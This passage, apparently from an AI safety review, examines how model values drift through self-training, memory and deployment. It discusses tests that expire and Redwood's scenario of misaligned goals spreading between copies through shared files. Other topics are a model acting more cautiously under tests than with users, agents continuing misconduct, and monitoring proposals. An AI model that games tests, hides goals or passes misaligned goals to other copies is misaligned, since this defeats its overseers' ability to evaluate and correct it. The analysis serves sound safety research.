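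One generation of models can still influence the next. A participant in the debate over Pope's essay noted that each new model is trained on much the same internet text as the last, and that older models can grade a newer one's answers during training. Human generations likewise share books, and the old teach the young. In this analogy, AI companies play the role of evolution by revising the code between generations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that AI is already creating or selecting better training data for next-generation models.

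*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects such training to the study of how languages change as they are passed on. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models are repeatedly trained on other models' output. A related idea from psychology is iterated learning, in which each learner learns only from what the previous one produced. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out what such a chain of learners converges to if they reason by the rules of probability.

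Suppose that every learner starts with a 75 percent leaning towards view A over view B. Someone who holds A gives an answer typical of A 80 percent of the time, and someone who holds B does so 20 percent of the time. Each learner sees one answer from its predecessor, revises its leaning by Bayes's rule, and adopts a view with the resulting probability. If the first teacher holds B, the chance that a learner holds A is 53 percent in the first generation after the teacher, 68 percent in the second and 73 percent in the third. Over further generations it settles at 75 percent, the leaning that all the learners started with, whichever view the first teacher held.

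If that leaning comes from human genes or a company's training code, and these stay fixed while each generation learns only from the last, values would gradually settle in one place. Human values have not settled like this in the past century. New generations also learned from things their parents had not experienced, such as antibiotics, mass schooling and reliable contraception. A model trained only on its predecessors' answers has no such outside source, but one also trained on new human writing does.

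In practice somebody selects which answers to pass on, and this selection can change a model's values quickly. One researcher measured the effect in a five-week project on "value dynamics", the study of how values change when AI systems help to produce their own training data. The researcher first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code, and scored each tendency from 0 to 1. The gambling score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. The code score measured how insecure the model's coding habits sounded in its answers to three questions about them.

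In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt and a judge kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the researcher measured its score on different prompts. The results followed a simple rule, that the model's next score is close to the average score of the answers the judge kept. The judge's effect on that average was also predictable:

average kept − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement

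Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. If the six answers average 0.4 with a spread of 0.2, and agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.5, and so should the model after training. (The formula needs no further factor because, when scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six lie on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean.)

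The breeder's equation, R = h²S, describes this process, with answers as the population under selection. Here h² is close to 1, because nearly the whole effect of the judge's selection reached the next round. If people were selected for an opinion, their genes would pass on less than half of the effect, and only once in about 28 years.

Across 340 rounds, the rule predicted the next score with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The advantage was much larger over whole runs. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher predicted the final score with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the movement came early. Once the candidate answers had become alike, the judge had little to choose between, and the score could get stuck. In one run, the researcher restored variety by mixing in answers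 from the original model, and the score began to move again. In another, the score had climbed almost to the top of the scale, but it fell after the researcher switched to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer. Each of these changes was tried only once.

Some runs that differed only in their random starting numbers went in opposite directions. The judge's agreement with the value changed as the answers changed, so small early differences could grow. Two companies using the same code and judge might therefore end up with models that hold different values, much as neighbouring countries with similar incomes can differ over religion.

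The project covered only two small models, short runs and two installed tendencies, so we can learn little from it about how moral views would move in a large model. Each round trained the same model further instead of starting a new one from scratch, so a round is closer to another year in an adult's life than to the birth of a new generation. Because the weights changed in every round, the results are evidence about training and cannot show what a model with frozen weights would do.

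## Whether drift after release is a separate risk from faults left by training

Before release, developers look for faults left by training, such as a willingness to help with crimes. If drift is only these faults appearing late, better training and wider tests should deal with it. But if it is a separate risk, a model could leave training without faults and still become dangerous later, and developers would get no warning from tests at release.

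### Why tests can expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that drift after release is a separate risk. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. Users get the model that was tested, so the results hold until the developer changes it. If a system keeps learning from its users, they no longer get the model that was tested. The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change slightly whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions.

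At release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives little help with known security holes and writes secure code. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so it learns to give way when anyone objects. It may also learn what a formal test looks like and behave more cautiously in one than it does with ordinary users. Nobody has attacked CodeBot or meant to change it, but the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately. The essay says that such an evaluation has a "half-life". If 2 percent of the findings that were still true became false each week, half would be out of date after about 34 weeks.

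Repeated testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests and may just learn to pass them. The safety training is also unprotected, because it is stored in the same weights that later learning overwrites.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes changes to a model's weights from memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model with frozen weights therefore can't forget its safety training the way CodeBot can. An operator can also delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

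The argument about tests still applies in part. Evaluators test f_w(m₀, q), where m₀ is an empty or standard memory. After six months, a user's agent computes f_w(m, q), where m is the notes it has collected. One note could cause the same loss of caution as in CodeBot, for instance "this user is a security professional, so requests for exploits are fine". *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's memory can fill with outdated assumptions while the tools it relies on change, so that a claim made at release becomes false although the system never failed a release test. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then silently got worse after its software condensed its memory.

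Even with frozen weights, a test result applies to a model together with its memory, and may no longer be valid when the memory changes. Restoring the old memory makes the result valid again, as long as the tasks and tools are the same.

### Dangerous goals that first appear in use

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a harmful long-term goal could arise and spread after release without any change to the weights. A model may behave well on nearly every input and take up such a goal only in rare conditions, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task with real resources. Tests before release rarely include these conditions. Once one running copy has the goal, it has a reason to pass it on to other copies, because more copies working towards it are more likely to succeed.

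A model with hidden bad goals from training would have to conceal them through most of its training and auditing. In Redwood's scenario, the model has no such goals before release, so Redwood thinks its scenario could happen with a less capable model.

Current models see only their present input, but Redwood argues that drift can still spread between copies because they share inputs. One copy can leave text in a codebase that others read, post on the internet, or alter the memory files and instructions of other copies. Redwood's example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent kept its misaligned goals after its context was summarized several times. The summaries may have carried false assumptions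 forward.

Redwood Research still considers the full scenario quite unlikely with current models, which plan poorly over long periods and are bad at hiding what they do, but it expects models to improve at both. It compared the risk reports of five companies and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during use. That report's overall risk assessment did not mention this discussion.

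These cases also don't settle whether the risk is separate. One could say that Grok adopted its persona, and the agent its false assumptions, because training had left both models too ready to take up whatever they read.

### The reply that drift is poor generalisation

That objection becomes stronger when one writes out the memory loop. In its second session, an agent with frozen weights does

a₂ = f_w(g_w(m₁, q₁, a₁), q₂)

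Apart from randomness in how a model picks its words, its behaviour in every session, including the two-hundredth, follows from its weights, its starting notes and its tasks. Experience gives the model inputs that nobody had tried, but the rule for turning input into output stays the same. On this view, drift is poor generalisation, meaning that a model trained on some inputs behaves badly on others. A model that takes up a harmful goal when given an ambitious task already had that fault when it left training.

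Some evidence suggests that apparent drift after release comes from faults left by training. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-exchange tests, but many were vulnerable to pressure that built up over long contexts. Anthropic reported, after assessing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found. It could not identify a single cause in training for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning in one incident, but such reasoning had decreased over successive models, and Anthropic hypothesizes that updated training was responsible for the decrease. In Atif and colleagues' simulated society, failure at the start was far more common than later drift.

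But the same reasoning applies to people, which weakens the reply. In v = f(g, e), a baby's genes and the process of growing up already determine what it would come to value in every possible environment, yet nobody concludes that the Detroit mothers had accepted childless couples all along. A model's drift is likewise already implied by its weights, but it can still be a real change that depends on what happens later.

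Even if training left the fault, a test at release might not have been able to find it. Suppose an agent does one of ten kinds of task each day. In two months it can go through 10⁶⁰ sequences, and evaluators can try only a few thousand. Some of what the agent will read, such as next month's messages from other agents, does not exist at release. *Agent Drift* (2026) starts from the same fact as the reply, that behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that work on training goals alone may not be enough.

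The reply is more convincing about ambitious harmful goals than about small shifts in manner or priorities. Training adjusts billions of weights over a huge number of steps, while notes only change text that those weights interpret. If training did not produce a long-term harmful goal, a few hundred rewrites of a text file seem less likely to. However, work after release continues from one session to the next, so a model has more reason to protect a goal then than during training, where tasks end and leave nothing behind.

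### Clearing the memory

Researchers can test whether an agent's notes caused a change by clearing them and giving the agent the same task again. If the behaviour returns to what it was at release, the notes were necessary for the change. If the agent behaves just as badly without the notes, the fault was in the weights from the beginning or the task has changed.

With frozen weights, an agent must return to its original behaviour, allowing for randomness, once everything it has stored is gone. If it does not, some stored information is still affecting it. Tallam's agent, for instance, kept much of its shift because he restored only its self-description. An agent may also have left comments in a codebase or messages to other agents, which it will read again next time.

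*DriftGuard* (2026) applies the test to individual memories. It runs the agent with and without a given memory and compares the agent's choice of tools, the details it passes to them and the order of its steps. A changed plan might be harmless, so the researchers also check whether a violation disappears when they neutralise the memory, as it should if the memory contributed to it. If neutralising a memory introduces a violation, they do not count that as harm from the memory.

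A comparison over time also needs a control for changes in the inputs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether ordinary, harmless use makes an agent with memory less safe over weeks. On a stream of emails, the measured risk rose over time in agents with and without memory, so the upward trend came from the emails. If the study had only included agents with memory, a researcher would have blamed the memory. Survey researchers face a similar problem when everyone's answers shift in the same year.

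Clearing the memory does not settle the dispute by itself, because both sides expect the behaviour to return. A fuller experiment would also change the model. Suppose two models, one an improved version of the other, both do the same tasks with and without a month's accumulated notes, and they violate instructions in the following percentages of runs (the figures are invented):

| | Empty memory | Accumulated notes |
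|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 12 |
| Improved model | 1 | 3 |

The notes add 11 points for the old model, and tests with an empty memory would show nothing wrong. Better training removes 9 of those points. Both "drift" and "training fault" are therefore correct descriptions of the same 12 percent. The failure depends on the weights and notes together, so no single figure can divide it between them, just as heritability cannot measure how much of one person's faith comes from genes.

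### What developers would do differently

Whether drift is described as a separate risk or as a fault left by training matters mostly because it affects where a developer spends money. A developer who sees drift as poor generalisation will train the model on long histories and hostile notes until it handles them well. This protects every copy at once, including copies whose notes nobody reads, but the notes become useless if the model is trained to ignore them.

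Both views support testing models with long histories. *Inherited Goal Drift* recommends simulating long tasks before release. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a method that needs fewer resources. Evaluators write a history in which an agent has begun to misbehave, cut it off partway, and let the model under test carry on. They record whether it continues, corrects or reports the misconduct. Early results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the misconduct. However, models are getting better at recognising histories they didn't write, so they may behave differently in these tests than in real use. The researchers also don't yet know how much of the continued misconduct is role-play.

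If the risk is separate, the developer also has to keep watching after release. Frozen weights make this easier, because misalignment can pass between sessions only through things like summaries, memory files, shared code and messages, which people can in principle inspect. Watching them all takes a lot of resources, and privacy and security may prevent it. A developer can also copy an agent's current notes, repeat the release tests using the copy and then delete it, much as Ding and colleagues did with their coding sessions, so that the agent, unlike CodeBot, learns nothing from the test.

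The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state before evaluators must test it again. The initiative meant this rule for changing weights, but the rule would work for notes too. Redwood wants risk reports to assess how stable a model's motives are throughout its use. Most reports now rely on the assumption that its motives at the start are representative.

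### Hanson's view that human values drift anyway

Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are treating a general feature of the future as specific to AI. On Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is highly plastic, that over the past 100,000 years it has changed at rates roughly in step with technology and the economy, and that those rates will rise more than fifty-fold within about a century. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps while we are still alive, and will be more powerful than we are. He writes that the future was never going to be "aligned", even without AI.

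At fifty times the present pace, a change like the one in American views of same-sex relations since 1990 would take about seven months. This calculation assumes too close a link between prosperity and values, because Jackson and Medvedev found the link weaker in Asia and Africa.

Hanson concedes that the most feared AI scenario differs from this default future. In that scenario, a single AI improves itself very quickly and kills everyone, and its descendants are machines. He doubts that it matters much whether descendants are machines, and he finds the speed implausible. He adds that anyone who fears AI far more than future people must believe that human descendants are much less likely than AIs to kill an older generation, however fast culture changes. One reader replied that Hanson had not put enough emphasis on the death of all humans as a difference.

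He later became much more worried about human drift itself. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that people can test a new fishing method by comparing catches, but a whole community adopts a new norm at once. Selection can act on the norm only if communities grow or die as a result of their values. Less successful cultures do copy more successful ones, which helps. But the activists he credits with much of the recent change can win an argument or a campaign without making their culture more successful. He fears that cultures have therefore been becoming maladaptive, or worse at sustaining themselves, for centuries, and he concludes, "Beware value change." South Korea's low birth rate fits this worry. A reader objected that new technology also spreads before anyone knows its long-term effects, and that it changes values too.

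This later view makes the earlier one less reassuring, because if ordinary change in human values is often harmful, more of the same change from AI would often be harmful too.

### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith agrees that Hanson has noticed something important and uncomfortable. To "other" the AIs is to fear them merely for being different. But Carlsmith argues that some differences, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder, do deserve fear, so the dispute depends on what the AIs would be like.

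Hanson expects AIs to have roughly human values because companies will design them for jobs that humans now do, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith calls this case "under-argued". He thinks that fitting into an economy does not guarantee humanlike values, and that laws protecting humans may not hold if AIs have most of the power. One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't see themselves as one group, and AIs may not either.

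Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to impose their values on us. Carlsmith answers that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we had not imposed our values on them. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad they failed, after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, a Greek plan to preserve slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

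Hanson attributes the change in values since the ancient Greeks mostly to competition, chance and new circumstances, and little of it to reasoning. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants. Carlsmith thinks this would give anyone who cares about the future more reason to control it, the opposite of Hanson's conclusion. He is still uneasy about such control, but says it need not fix today's opinions forever, since people can leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection.

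The history of American views on same-sex relations partly supports both accounts. A legislator who met married same-sex couples from her district learned something relevant and may have changed her mind for a good reason. Someone who changed their view because party leaders did, and changed back when the leaders did, fits Hanson's account better.

Hanson's view implies that good training is not enough for AI. Parents can raise their children well and still have grandchildren whose values they would reject. Whether a similar change in AI counts as drift or just new training depends on which of the three mappings between people and models one accepts.

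### Where people and models differ

Even if human values drift, a released model's drift is easier to control than a human population's in some respects and more dangerous in others.

| | People | Copies of a model with frozen weights and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a change | Nobody can restore a person's earlier state | An operator can delete the notes or go back to an earlier version |
| Variety | People differ in genes and history | Copies have the same weights and differ only in context |
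| Speed | Lasting change usually takes years | Change can take hours |
| What lasts | Memory, habits and friends, mostly outside anyone's control | What the developer, the owner or the agent chooses to store |

Restoring an agent to an earlier version erases whatever useful things it has learned since and does not undo its past actions. If its notes led it to make a hospital's code public, deleting the notes will not make the code private again.

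Because copies of a model are identical, evaluators can test one and learn about all the others in the same context, but they can't learn about a whole country by interviewing one person. However, if a thousand copies read the same misleading note, they will tend to react alike, whereas a human population is more varied and some people will usually resist.

An agent that starts a new session every half hour has 336 sessions a week. A person attending weekly meetings would need over six years to reach that number. An agent's owner might have only a weekend to notice a change in outlook and respond to it, while human institutions have usually had years.

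The most important difference may be that developers control which changes last. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough changes to its weights or memory, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed, imperfect tests. The argument they give for it is that there may be many more ways to be misaligned and look good than to be aligned. But they point out that hidden misalignment is also a very specific state, so it is not obvious why drift should lead there. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents.

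One simulation of how selection might work used 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. In it, developers removed the misaligned agents they could detect and replaced them with new, aligned ones whose traits came from the current population. Agents that drifted quickly soon disappeared, so drift slowed over time. But when few slow-drifting agents existed at the start, undetectable misalignment had more time to build up. Selection can therefore produce stable agents or merely agents whose drift nobody detects.

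Clymer and colleagues also find it reassuring that some people keep roughly the same values for over a decade. Kiley and Vaisey's panels support them over periods of a few years, but older Americans became more tolerant over three decades, so slow change can add up.

### A frozen model in a changing society

A model can also go wrong by staying the same while the society around it changes. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well four models represent changes in national values. They used World Values Survey results from 40 countries that took part at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked each model to estimate what share of a country's people would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions, then plotted the estimates and the survey results on the same two axes.

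When the researchers named only the country, the models came fairly close to its latest surveyed position. Their average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, while the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. To measure how out of date each model's answers were, the researchers found the survey round they matched best and counted the years from that round to the latest one. They then named the year as well, and compared how far the models moved each country over time with how far it had actually moved.

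| | Average years behind the latest survey | Share of real change reproduced | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0 |

The shares of change are medians for the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey. For the four countries that had hardly changed, the models' estimates showed some movement that had not occurred. The countries counted as reversals, such as Japan and Indonesia, moved one way and then turned back. Naming the year of the latest survey barely improved the models' estimates for that year.

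The average lag hides large differences between countries. The latest survey was the best match for about 36 percent of countries with Claude and 57 percent with Gemini and Qwen, so the remaining countries were much further behind. The study also measured the models' descriptions of societies, which can differ from the values the models act on. Daryani and colleagues note that the models may contain better historical information that simply mentioning the year does not bring out.

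A lag of this size can still matter. American acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2018, so a model with information seven years old would have understated it by about 13 points. Republican support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2022, so a model with information from that year would now overstate it by 18 points. The lag grows by a year for each year that a model with frozen weights stays in use.

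A developer can train a new model on recent text but must then repeat the testing. Adding recent survey results to the existing model's context would be quicker, though Daryani and colleagues did not try it. This would work only if the new text overrode what the model had learned in training. If text in the context can easily do this, misleading notes can also change the model more easily.
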